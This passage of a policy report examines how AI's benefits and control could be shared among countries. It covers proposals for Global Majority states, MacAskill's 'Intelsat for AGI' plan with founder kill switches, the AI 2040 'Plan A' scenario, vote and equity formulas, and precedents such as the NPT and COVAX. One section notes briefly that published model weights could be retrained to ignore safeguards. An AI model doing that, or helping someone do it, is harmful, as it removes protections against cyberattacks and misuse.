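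Published models and training give countries more to keep than a subscription does. But China has far less compute than the United States and little to spare. Neither country is offering poor countries what they would need to train leading models of their own, so both offers would spread the use of AI much more than the ability to build it.

### Proposals for the Global Majority

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) sets out four ideas from a workshop of experts from rich and poor countries. "Global Majority" means the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most people live. The workshop's organisers hoped India would promote the ideas at the AI summit it hosted in February 2026.

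The most ambitious proposal is a public infrastructure for AI, modelled on the Indian system that lets people send money between banks by phone. Countries would share models, data and software that anyone could adapt for health, farming or schools. The first hub could run on Indian supercomputers, give partner countries computing time and train their officials. The organisers cite N-ATLAS, an open Nigerian model that works in several languages, as an example of what countries could contribute. India could withdraw the computing time, just as an American company could, but partner countries would keep the models. Having a second supplier would also strengthen their position with American suppliers.

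Another proposal is to pool AI patents, as patent holders in medicine have done so that other manufacturers could make cheap versions of their drugs. This may work less well for AI. A drug patent has to describe the drug, whereas AI companies protect their best models mainly by keeping the weights and training methods secret. A licence to use a patented technique would not give a Kenyan company those weights or training methods.

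The workshop also proposed that Global Majority countries lead a review of what AI does after its release, recording both the uses that help people and harms such as biometric surveillance and the exploitation of workers who label data. This could help governments avoid bad purchases. The last proposal was for countries to form groups around shared needs, such as cloud computing or training, instead of dividing into North and South. These groups might negotiate lower prices. All four proposals could make AI more useful in poor countries, but none would give them compute on the scale of the leaders.

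### Whether wide sharing is too dangerous

The main objection to sharing is that capable AI can do great harm if misused. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That skill would help an attacker as much as a defender. If a developer published the weights of such a model, users could retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies. Chips are easier to track, but a buyer can resell them or rent them out. On this view, a few countries should keep the most dangerous systems to themselves, even if that preserves their lead.

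The objection is strong against sharing the weights of the most capable models, but much weaker against other forms of sharing. A developer can watch how people use a model on its servers and block dangerous requests. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 also shows that a company can give the public most of a model's abilities while holding back the most dangerous ones. Foreign programmers would still have access, although the filters also block some harmless work.

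Training doctors to use AI, collecting speech in Hausa, or sharing a model that criminals can already download adds very little to the risk of a cyberattack. The Oxford organisers ask for safeguards along with openness, and suggest conditional open licences and controlled settings for experiments.

Keeping AI from poor countries also creates security risks. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced tools to defend themselves. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, a bank in Lilongwe receives the same update as a bank in New York. But nobody in the first group of partners would have checked software written only for Malawi's tax office, and an attacker with a similar model could search it for flaws.

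Security and independence still conflict, because the safest way to share a powerful model is through servers that the supplier can switch off, which gives the recipient the least control. Limiting when the supplier can cut off access would reduce this conflict. In June Anthropic argued that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process based on technical facts. If foreign customers could also appeal to an independent body, a supplier would have to give evidence before cutting off an entire country, but could still stop an attacker quickly.

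## Votes in joint AI projects, and rules that let national shares change

A country that rents a foreign model has no say in whether the supplier cuts it off, even if it owns non-voting shares in the supplier. Some proposals would therefore give governments votes in the body that builds or regulates the most capable AI. These votes could change the ranking of states if poor countries had enough to win some decisions, or if the rules shifted votes to them over time.

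### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed plan for a group of democracies to build AGI together and agree not to train frontier models anywhere else without the project's permission. He calls the plan Intelsat for AGI, after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He presents it as work in progress and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong.

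The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan makes almost all the leading chips but would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join later. Companies and other governments could become non-founding members by buying equity.

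| Who holds the equity | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | yes |
| Non-founding members, who buy it in stages | 23% | only for countries |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | unclear |

Countries would receive half of the reserved 10% in equal amounts and the other half in proportion to population. To be in good standing, a country must not have trained very large models without permission or attacked a member, for example by hacking.

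A simple majority of votes settles most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. These decisions include how to limit the values the AI may have, when to release a model, whether a country is in good standing, and whether to change the treaty. Every country that has put in more than 1% of the investment gets a seat on the board of governors.

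MacAskill also tries to make these limits on American power hard to evade. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could unlock the model unless six founders agreed. These powers might protect Japan or Britain better than any vote, but no country in the Global South would have them.

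Non-members in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also receive part of the profits and a "fair share of newly-valuable resources". A country that lost good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Only members could buy frontier chips, so non-members could use good AI but would have little chance of ever building their own.

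### What the reserved equity would be worth

The Global South has about 130 of the UN's 193 members and 5.4 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people. If every country were in good standing, the Global South would receive about two-thirds of each half of the reserve, or 6.6% of the project's equity. Its share would be 7.1% if the founders took nothing from the reserve because they already have equity. Both figures are well under half of the Global South's 18% share of world output at market prices.

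| | Reserved equity, as a share of the whole project | Share of world output | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.3% | 18% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.9% | 2% | 15% |
| Global South | 6.6% | 18% | 65% |

Results would vary widely among poor countries. Malawi's share of the project would be about four times its share of world output, mostly because half of the reserve is divided equally among all countries. India's would be little more than a quarter of its share of output. Sub-Saharan Africa's combined share would be close to its share of output.

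If the project's profits equalled 5% of world output, the Global South would receive about $420 billion a year, or $77 per person. A single company with the same profits would pay $190 per person under the Windfall Clause. If the project came to earn most of the world's income, the Global South's share of that income would fall from 18% towards 7%.

The Global South could prevent this by buying another 11% of the project, almost half of the equity for sale. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If investors paid that much for the 90% of equity outside the reserve, 11% would cost about $122 billion, roughly half a percent of the Global South's annual output. India could afford its part, but Malawi would find it much harder. A board seat alone would cost Malawi more than $10 billion, about three-quarters of its annual output. China, France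 and the largest American companies might want the same equity.

### Who could outvote whom

The draft treaty does not make clear whether the reserved equity carries votes. It allocates votes in proportion to equity and excludes only companies and individuals, so the reserved equity would seem to carry them. But it also lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits that members get over non-members, which suggests the opposite. MacAskill says the United States would have 52% of the votes. That fits better with the reserved equity carrying votes, because otherwise the American share would be at least 58%.

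Even if the reserve votes, the founders would have 67% of the votes, just above the two-thirds they need. They could make any major decision, including rewriting the treaty, without any outside votes. If the Global South bought all the equity for sale and voted as one, it would have just under 30%, too little to block anything.

The votes of a bloc of poor countries with 6.6% would matter more if the founders disagreed. On a major decision, the United States needs almost 15 percentage points from others, which is nearly all the other founders hold. If Germany refused, the United States would have to look for votes elsewhere, and the bloc could ask for something in return. But the countries that had bought equity could offer their votes too, perhaps asking for less.

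### MacAskill's defence of the terms

MacAskill admits that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He is unhappy about this but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give several countries some real control over AGI. The United States leads in AI, and he thinks the most likely alternative is that it builds AGI alone and other countries get no votes. A small group can also reach agreement faster.

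The founders outside the United States could bargain by threatening to withhold chip-making machines, sell to China instead, close their markets to American AI, stop their citizens from working on it or build a rival project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes such a project for "bridge powers", without the United States or China, and cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Its members would have more weight there than in a project with an American majority. But all countries other than the United States and China together have only about 18% of the AI compute acquired since 2022, so they would start far behind.

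Most poor countries cannot make such threats, which helps explain why the plan offers them so little. India is a partial exception because of its large market and many engineers.

Feasibility is a good defence of the 52% but a weaker one of the 10%. If the project gave away the 23% it plans to sell, using the same formula as for the reserve, the Global South would have about 22% of the equity, more than its share of world output. The founders would have to find about $256 billion of the $1 trillion themselves. This is a lot of money, and the American part would be about 0.6% of one year's US output. But the United States would keep its majority, and the founders would still have two-thirds of the votes.

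### How the American share of Intelsat fell

The original Intelsat shows that a leading state can later accept a smaller share. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States could have built a satellite network alone but chose to share it, largely to win over poorer countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The American negotiators left out developing countries because they expected those countries to ask for one vote each and thought it would be easy to persuade them to join later.

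Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. Domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres counted, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico increased the American share. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on new members' total votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Important decisions needed 12.5% beyond the American share, and therefore at least some European support. After 60 days without agreement on matters such as the budget or a launch, 8.5% was enough, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share.

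The interim agreements also required Washington to call a conference on permanent terms. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much Americans used the system, and transferred the system's management from an American company to Intelsat itself. Intelsat then regularly recalculated each member's ownership based on its use of the satellites. Members whose traffic had grown faster than average bought equity from the others, and by the 1990s the American share had fallen to about a fifth. The new agreement also created an assembly in which every country had one vote, and let groups of small users from the same region share a seat on the board.

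The United States accepted these terms partly because the most important choices came early. It wanted satellites that could serve the whole world, including places where telephone companies saw little profit, and cared less about control once they were in orbit. Both sides also expected the American lead in technology to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the bargain would appeal less to Washington if its lead in AI were likely to grow. Davidson's model, in which economies grow faster as they get larger, gives a reason to expect a growing lead.

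In a joint AI project, a rule that ties ownership to use could also work against poor countries. If use meant the number of people who had tried a chatbot, developing countries would own a large share, since they have nearly 70% of users. If it meant money spent or computing power consumed, a few rich countries would own most of the project, and poor countries that adopted AI slowly would lose equity as well as income.

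Intelsat's benefits to poor countries also depended on rich countries continuing to want the system. Its rules stopped it from charging poor countries more than others, even where poor countries had no alternative. By the 1990s, companies in rich countries had their own satellites and cables, and the Cold War was over. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

### Plan A

Another plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, starts from a deal between two rivals, the United States and China, to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, published this detailed scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

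Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two governments would control AI chips. They would order the few companies that design and make the chips to sell only to licensed customers. They would then trace the existing chips, of which Alexander and his co-authors expect them to find 98.5%, and move them into data centres that the other side's inspectors could enter. Private companies would still train models there, but the two governments would cap the models' capabilities and raise the cap together.

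Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also wants to narrow the gaps between countries. In an interview for 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), he says that the leaders should "let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier". Every developer would have to publish its training methods. He expects that others would reach the leaders' level if the leaders waited at the ceiling while everyone else read their methods.

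This could change the ranking near the top. China would gain most, and companies in France, Japan or India might also catch up. A Kenyan company could read the same methods, but it would need licensed chips to use them, and Washington and Beijing would control the licences. The plan would also stop companies from publishing the weights of new frontier models, so poor countries would lose the backup that open Chinese models give them now. There is a serious reason for the ban, since anyone could use the weights to design weapons or start a secret project.

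### Observers and hosts

Alexander describes the other countries in the deal as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it created. He adds that their participation is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

To deter cheating, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where each could easily reach the other's. If the deal collapsed, each side would expect to lose its new machines, an arrangement the authors call mutually assured compute destruction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* also describes kill switches controlled by the rival as a further safeguard.

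The scenario, as quoted in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, offers the hosts, Canada and Mongolia, money, jobs and "a share in the new AI economy". Mongolia's share of the world's compute by location would become enormous, but it could not decide what the machines did, and having them there would make it a target. A reader quoted by Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on these terms. Mowshowitz thinks the economic benefits could persuade them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario treats the two countries as convenient locations when they are sovereign states with their own interests. If he is right, a host might demand real authority over the data centres, and Plan A would then give it more power than intended.

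The scenario has no fixed votes. Governments ban a training practice everywhere if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique on LessWrong, argues that this amounts to a contest of strength, and that states sign agreements partly to settle disputes some other way. A member of the Plan A team replied that they would gladly adopt a better structure if it worked, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present one.

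A formal vote could give smaller countries a lot of influence. If the United States and China each had 40% of the votes, the countries with the other 20% would decide every dispute between them. According to the critique, neither power would probably accept this. They seem to have little reason to, unless they feared deadlock more than being outvoted.

### A cap on growth

Under Plan A, governments also cap economic growth at one doubling a year by limiting compute and letting countries trade permits for it. Alexander explains that without a cap, America might grow by 150% a year and China by 100%. America's economy would then grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and America could easily crush China.

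If every country has the same growth cap, the leaders can't pull away from each other once they are growing at the maximum rate, but no one can catch up with them either. Under a cap of 100% a year, a poor country growing at 50%, which is extremely fast by today's standards, would still see the ratio of the leaders' economies to its own grow almost 18-fold in a decade. The cap would help poor countries catch up only if it were lower for the leaders than for everyone else.

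*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) takes as its model the European Union's carbon market, in which companies trade a limited number of permits to pollute. Regulators would limit compute in the same way, and money from auctioning the permits could pay for AI infrastructure in emerging economies. The richest buyers at auction would still get most of the compute. If governments instead gave each country permits in proportion to its population, a poor country could sell its permits, as it might at first, or keep them and build data centres. This would give it flexible influence as well as income.

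### Floors and population weights

A floor would stop a country's share from falling below some level but let it rise. The original Intelsat had one, but it protected the strongest member. A floor for poor countries could be lower than their present share and still be worth a great deal. In Latham-Proença's scenario of a ten-year lag, a floor at 9% of world income would cost the rest of the world about 4% of that income a year, less than a third of the cost of a full freeze. Average income in the Global South would be about $41,000 instead of $22,000. The floor should not rise every time a country's share does, or it would gradually become a freeze.

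Allocating votes in a joint project by population would raise poor countries' shares much more, giving the Global South 65% of the votes and the United States 4%. The United States would have no reason to join on these terms while it could build AGI without the others. The votes would also belong to governments, including some that don't hold elections.

Plan A's epilogue, which deals with space, uses something close to population weights. According to a reader's comment on *AI 2040: Plan A*, every person would receive about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe and could sell it. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that sales would soon restore the old distribution of wealth. In the 1990s, Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to the people who became oligarchs. The essay proposes forbidding people to sell or pledge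 their claims. The commenter thinks the danger is smaller, because there may not be enough money on Earth to buy most of the claims.

The same choice would arise if governments held shares in an AI project. An indebted government might sell its country's stake to survive an election, leaving later generations without it. A complete ban on sales would protect them, but the country could not exchange the stake for something it needed more. Letting governments sell the income for a few years at a time, but never the stake itself, would prevent a permanent loss and still give the country some flexibility.

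### Moving from output to population over 30 years

States could also begin with shares the leaders might accept and move gradually to fairer ones. Climate negotiators have discussed a rule like this since the early 1990s under the name "contraction and convergence", which comes from the Global Commons Institute, a small British campaign group. The world would set a shrinking limit on total emissions. Each country's allowance would start near its actual emissions and move, by an agreed date, to an equal amount per person.

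Suppose a joint AI project divided its votes and profits in year 0 according to each country's share of world output at market prices. Over the next 30 years, each country's share would move in equal yearly steps to its share of world population. In year *t*, the share would be (1 − *t*/30) × output share + (*t*/30) × population share. The table uses 2026 figures for output and population.

| Share of votes and profits | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
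|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 19% | 11% | 4% |
| China | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| India | 3% | 8% | 13% | 18% |
| European Union | 18% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2% | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| Everyone else | 34% | 36% | 39% | 41% |

The Global South's combined share would rise from 18% to 65% and pass half in year 21. Sub-Saharan Africa would end above 20% if the formula used each year's population, because its population is growing much faster than the world's. Negotiators might prefer to fix the population figures at the start, so that no government could gain votes by encouraging births or inflating its census.

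China's share would stay the same because its share of output happens to match its share of population. The United States would fall behind China in year 13 and behind India in year 19. Washington would therefore see the schedule as a plan to put China first, even though China would gain nothing from it directly. A separate cap on each country's votes, such as 15%, could make the schedule easier to accept, since neither rival could then dominate.

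The profits would be easier to give up than the votes. Under contraction and convergence, total emissions shrink, so rich countries have to cut theirs sharply. But an AI project's profits might grow quickly enough to make up for a smaller share. If profits grew by 10% a year, they would be about 17 times as large after 30 years, and the American part would be 2.7 times as large. The American part would end up larger than it started as long as profits grew by more than 6.4% a year. If profits grew by only 2% a year, the American part would fall by almost three-quarters.

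### Whether a leading state would keep its promise

A gradual schedule is risky because the leader receives its benefits early and makes its largest sacrifices late. Even if profits grew by 10% a year, the amount going to the United States would peak around year 25 and then shrink. Cutting the American share each year by about 6% of its previous level would avoid this decline, but it would take more from the United States in the early years, when it would be deciding whether to sign.

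Suppose the project's profits in year 20 are again $6.3 trillion. The United States would receive 11%, or about $0.7 trillion, but it would have $1.6 trillion if it could leave with its original 26%. It would have a financial reason to stay only if leaving cost it more than $0.9 trillion a year, perhaps because other members withheld chips, closed their markets or switched off the data centres on their territory. Such threats would be serious in 2026, but by year 20 the United States might make all its own chips and need much less from anyone.

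Other members could protect themselves by taking real control early, while the leader still needed them. Under MacAskill's plan, founders hold kill switches and parts of the encrypted model from the beginning. If a group of African countries and India had the same powers, the United States could not simply leave with the project's models and machines. But spies could penetrate any additional government that held these powers, or that government might use its switch for blackmail, so the founders would have a security reason to refuse as well as a selfish one.

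A leader might also keep its promise because it had grown uncertain about its own future. Americans who expected China or India to overtake them anyway could prefer a gradual, agreed decline to a sudden one. The United States made a similar calculation over Intelsat. This reasoning would not persuade a government that expected AI to make its lead permanent. Contraction and convergence also never became a binding climate rule, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state chooses its own target. An AI enforcer could in principle hold a leader to the schedule, but the leader would first have to agree.

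### Reviews that states cannot put off

If states cannot agree on a schedule, they can at least agree to negotiate again. MacAskill takes this idea from Intelsat. His treaty is interim, and members must make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever comes first. He also thinks the project should avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

The gap between economies could widen greatly in the five years after AGI. An economy that doubled every two years would be almost six times as large by the deadline, while one that grew by 10% a year would be only 60% larger. Poor countries would then negotiate from a much weaker position than they have now. A review before AGI would protect them better, although the founders would know less about what they were dividing. The draft also lets an expert committee decide, if necessary, when AGI has arrived. Choosing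 the committee is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently do it alone.

The rule that applies when talks fail matters as much as the date. If the old shares remain in force, the leader can keep them by refusing to agree. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have been able to protect their vetoes this way since 1945. If failed talks instead triggered a small automatic transfer, say one percentage point a year from each of the largest holders to the countries with the fewest votes per person, the leader would lose votes by delaying. But the leader would foresee this when it signed, and might agree only to a very small transfer.

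A review can redistribute votes and future profits, but it is much harder to take back land, orbits or asteroids that a country has already built on. Plan A considers a way around this for space, according to the essay on permanent inequality. Governments would distribute 10% of space resources now, another 10% in a century, another in a millennium, and so on. A country that was poor when AGI arrived would get little in the early rounds if shares followed wealth, but most of the resources would still be unclaimed when it had become richer or the rules had become fairer. The leaders would have to leave valuable resources unused for a very long time, and each would need to be sure the others were doing the same.

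## Prospects for international sharing

Any rule that moves money or votes towards poor countries needs the consent of states that could keep more by refusing. A leading state might consent because it wants to help, or because it gets something in return. States have funded vaccines and famine relief out of generosity, but great powers have rarely given up their rank for that reason. The prospects for sharing therefore depend largely on what leading states stand to gain, and on whether poor countries have anything they need.

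### Five difficulties

Dennis and colleagues list five difficulties for any scheme to share AI's benefits. Sharing could be redundant, intractable or dangerous. Other foreign-policy goals could also limit it, and powerful states could use it for coercion.

Sharing would be unnecessary if markets spread AI quickly. By early 2025 people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and prices were falling. But even low prices can be too high for poor people. Dennis and colleagues calculate that moderate use of a leading model, a million tokens sent and a million received each month, then cost about $18, which was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. The same use would cost $48 with Claude Fable 5.2. That is almost a month's output per person in Malawi, though cheaper models are good enough for many tasks.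 About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access. Markets spread the use of AI much better than control over it, so even a very successful market might leave the ranking of states unchanged.

Sharing may be intractable because many governments and companies would have to make sacrifices that nobody could force on them. They would also have to coordinate, since data is of little use without chips, or chips without electricity. Most rich countries have missed the UN's aid target for decades, so poor countries have reason to doubt new promises. Dennis and colleagues reply that donors can build trust by starting with cheap, safe projects, such as internet connections and AI tools for clinics and farms. This is sensible, but a government willing to pay for such projects may still refuse to give up a tenth of its votes.

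Developers can limit the risk of misuse by monitoring access to their models. Sharing could also intensify a race. If shared chips or training methods narrow the gap between two countries, the one behind may decide that it can win, and both may cut short their safety tests. Sharing profits could have the opposite effect, because a country that expects part of the gains loses less by staying out of the race. A donor worried about racing would therefore give money but hold back the means to build AI, even though those means would do the most to change the ranking of states.

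Governments also become less willing to share a technology as it becomes more important to their security. Dennis and colleagues point out that rivals still share when both sides benefit. The United States gives other countries, including China, data on objects in orbit, because a collision could endanger everyone's satellites. It could share AI tools for detecting epidemics for the same reason. But such sharing is possible because the country that shares gives up little of its advantage.

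Coercion could begin before any sharing. A state could restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. An American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and Indonesia. Whatever its purpose, the rule gives Washington a restriction it could offer to relax. Dennis and colleagues want recipients to help design sharing schemes, and want donors to give credible assurances that they will keep their commitments. A recipient would be safer still if it had a second supplier or received things that nobody could take back.

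### Whether sharing would strengthen the leaders

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that sharing is likely to reinforce the dominance of the United States and China. Both governments treat AI as a matter of national security and can use gifts of AI to win allies. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare this to rivalry through foreign aid, but think AI sharing could do more to shape the world order, because middle powers play a smaller part in supplying AI than in giving aid. A government that disliked the terms of American aid could turn to Germany or Japan, but it has little choice beyond American and Chinese companies for the most capable AI.

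*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a cycle that would strengthen this effect. Investment in AI gives the leading countries more say over technical standards and rules, and this influence helps them attract more investment.

Justen (2024) argues in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that the United States would gain by rewarding other countries for cooperating. It could offer them money, military protection or monitored access to its models, perhaps ones a generation or more behind its best. In return, they could agree to stop dangerous AI projects or help keep chips away from a rival. Justen cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent, under which the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion after the Second World War and gained stronger allies and better markets.

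Justen distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves relative power about the same, from power sharing, which changes it. He thinks sharing benefits might be enough to win cooperation on safety rules, but not to persuade China to give up its most advanced AI projects. China would fear that the United States could break the deal later and leave it with nothing. The United States might therefore have to give China real power, such as a veto over how the leading models are used. A very large, irrevocable payment would also start to count as power sharing.

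Both arguments can be right, since the United States may gain a great deal by sharing, and much of what Justen wants it to get in return would help it stay ahead. He suggests the United States may need to share power when it wants another state to give up something significant. Malawi has no frontier AI project to give up, so at best it would probably receive benefits and not power. Justen worries that some states might speed up their AI projects to be rewarded for stopping, but the poorest countries could not afford to try this.

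Wiaterek and Snoeij hoped that India would use its large market to demand better terms for poor countries in general. In April 2025 they asked what mechanisms governments could put in place within 6 to 18 months. When that period ended in October 2026, there was no binding scheme to share AI's benefits worldwide.

### How earlier promises turned out

Poor countries have received promises of this kind before. The table compares four well-known ones with a smaller agreement on influenza that has worked better.

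| Agreement | What poor countries were to receive | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Help with peaceful nuclear technology | An aid fund of about €90 million a year; reactors mostly for countries that could pay or borrow |
| Law of the Sea, 1982 | A share of seabed mining revenue, and mining technology | A 1994 revision removed the duty to transfer technology; no revenue by 2025 |
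| Nagoya Protocol, 2010 | A share of the benefits from their plants, animals and microbes | Scattered and mostly small payments |
| COVAX, 2020 | Most of 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 | About half on time; nearly 2 billion by the end of 2023 |
| Influenza framework, 2011 | Money from vaccine makers, and a share of vaccines in a pandemic | $28 million a year; no influenza pandemic has tested the vaccine contracts |

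The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for a freeze, because it made a ranking of states official and offered compensation to those ranked lower. Under the treaty, only countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and all other members promised never to acquire one. In return, Article IV gave them a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. Article VI committed every member to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

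The International Atomic Energy Agency provides technical help in about 150 countries, in areas such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. Its main fund for this work relies on voluntary contributions and comes to less than two euro cents a year per person in the Global South. Power reactors have spread mostly through sales. Africa's only working nuclear power station is in South Africa, and Russia is building another in Egypt with the help of a $25 billion loan.

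India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear suppliers nevertheless agreed in 2008 to trade with India, largely because the United States wanted it as a partner. A large country outside the treaty could therefore get better terms than many small countries that had obeyed it.

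When the treaty came up for renewal in 1995, its members extended it indefinitely. By agreeing to this, the states without nuclear weapons gave up the threat of letting it lapse. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000, but the same five countries are still the only recognised nuclear-weapon states.

Poor countries won much more generous terms on seabed mining, at least on paper. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the international seabed the "common heritage of mankind" and created an authority to manage them. Under one payment option, a mining company would have paid the authority 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that. Mining companies would also have had to sell their technology on fair terms to the Enterprise, the authority's own mining company. Rich countries would have helped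 finance the Enterprise's first mine.

The United States voted against the convention, and most other industrial countries did not join. A 1994 agreement then removed the compulsory transfer of technology, the duty to finance the first mine and the fixed payment rates. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined. Other rich countries ratified the convention after these changes, but the United States still has not. By 2025 nobody had mined the international seabed commercially, so there was no revenue to share. In April that year President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, without the authority's approval.

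One of the original terms survived. A company from a rich country that applies for a mining site must generally offer an area big enough for two mines, and the authority reserves half of it for developing countries or the Enterprise. Nauru and Tonga have used this rule to sponsor exploration by companies they do not own. The rule gives them some bargaining power, and it worked because they received the legal claim at the start, when the companies gave up little.

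The Nagoya Protocol requires users of genetic resources to get the consent of the country that provides them and to agree on how to share the benefits. In South Africa, the rooibos tea industry agreed in 2019 to pay Khoi and San communities 1.5% of the price farmers receive. The first annual payment, in 2022, was about $700,000. Rooibos farmers need land where the plant grows, so they cannot easily avoid paying. A drug company, however, can often download a plant's genetic sequence without obtaining the plant itself. In 2025 governments launched a fund to share the benefits of such data. Companies that profit from the data should contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, but the payments are voluntary.

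The COVAX alliance bought Covid-19 vaccines for countries around the world, including 92 lower-income ones that would get donated doses. Rich countries had already reserved most of the early supply directly from manufacturers. COVAX depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and when infections surged in India in 2021, the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports for months. By April, low-income countries had received 0.2% of the doses given worldwide. COVAX eventually delivered almost as many doses as it had planned, but most of the second billion came after many rich countries had offered their people boosters. India's decision was understandable, but it gives other poor countries reason to be careful about relying on India for AI.

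In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu virus to the World Health Organization, because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to the influenza agreement four years later, in which governments agreed that companies using the organisation's influenza network would together pay $28 million a year. Vaccine makers also sign contracts to reserve part of their production, typically about a tenth, for the organisation in a pandemic.

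Givers were more likely to keep their promises when they continued to need something from the recipients. Vaccine makers need new samples as viruses change, and tea companies need rooibos every year. Reactor sales continued because the sellers made money or gained influence. It also helped when recipients got something at the start, such as a reserved mining site. Delivery was weakest when payment depended on an industry that did not yet exist, when everyone wanted the same scarce goods, or when users could copy what they needed. All three problems could affect AI, because its largest profits lie in the future, chips are scarce, and developers can copy data.

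### Where talks stand in late 2026

The only forum open to every country is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of emerging agreement, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. One is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop AI and benefit from it. The co-chairs call for sustained investment but name no amount or donor.

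*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group in the UN's consultations to rank building poor countries' AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. At the Dialogue itself, governments disagreed about human rights: the European Union wanted AI rules based on them, while the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention them. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) therefore sees access to AI as the only theme on which the Dialogue could produce commitments. In Geneva, António Guterres asked for "locked-in access" for developing countries.

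The next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on the most important issues. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the work done before then will determine whether this succeeds. Governments have not yet agreed to any later sessions.

The UN has also set up a scientific panel of 40 experts with a three-year term. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In its first report, the panel argues that the AI divide comes from unequal power to influence how AI develops, as well as from unequal access. It chose not to recommend policies, fearing that this would politicise its evidence.

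India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in its series to be held in the Global South. By March, 92 countries had signed its declaration, according to the South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries. The declaration refers to a charter on wider access to AI's basic resources and a platform for sharing successful uses of AI. It is aspirational and does not oblige signatories to provide money or chips. India got poor countries' priorities onto the agenda but did not make any frontier AI state pay for them.

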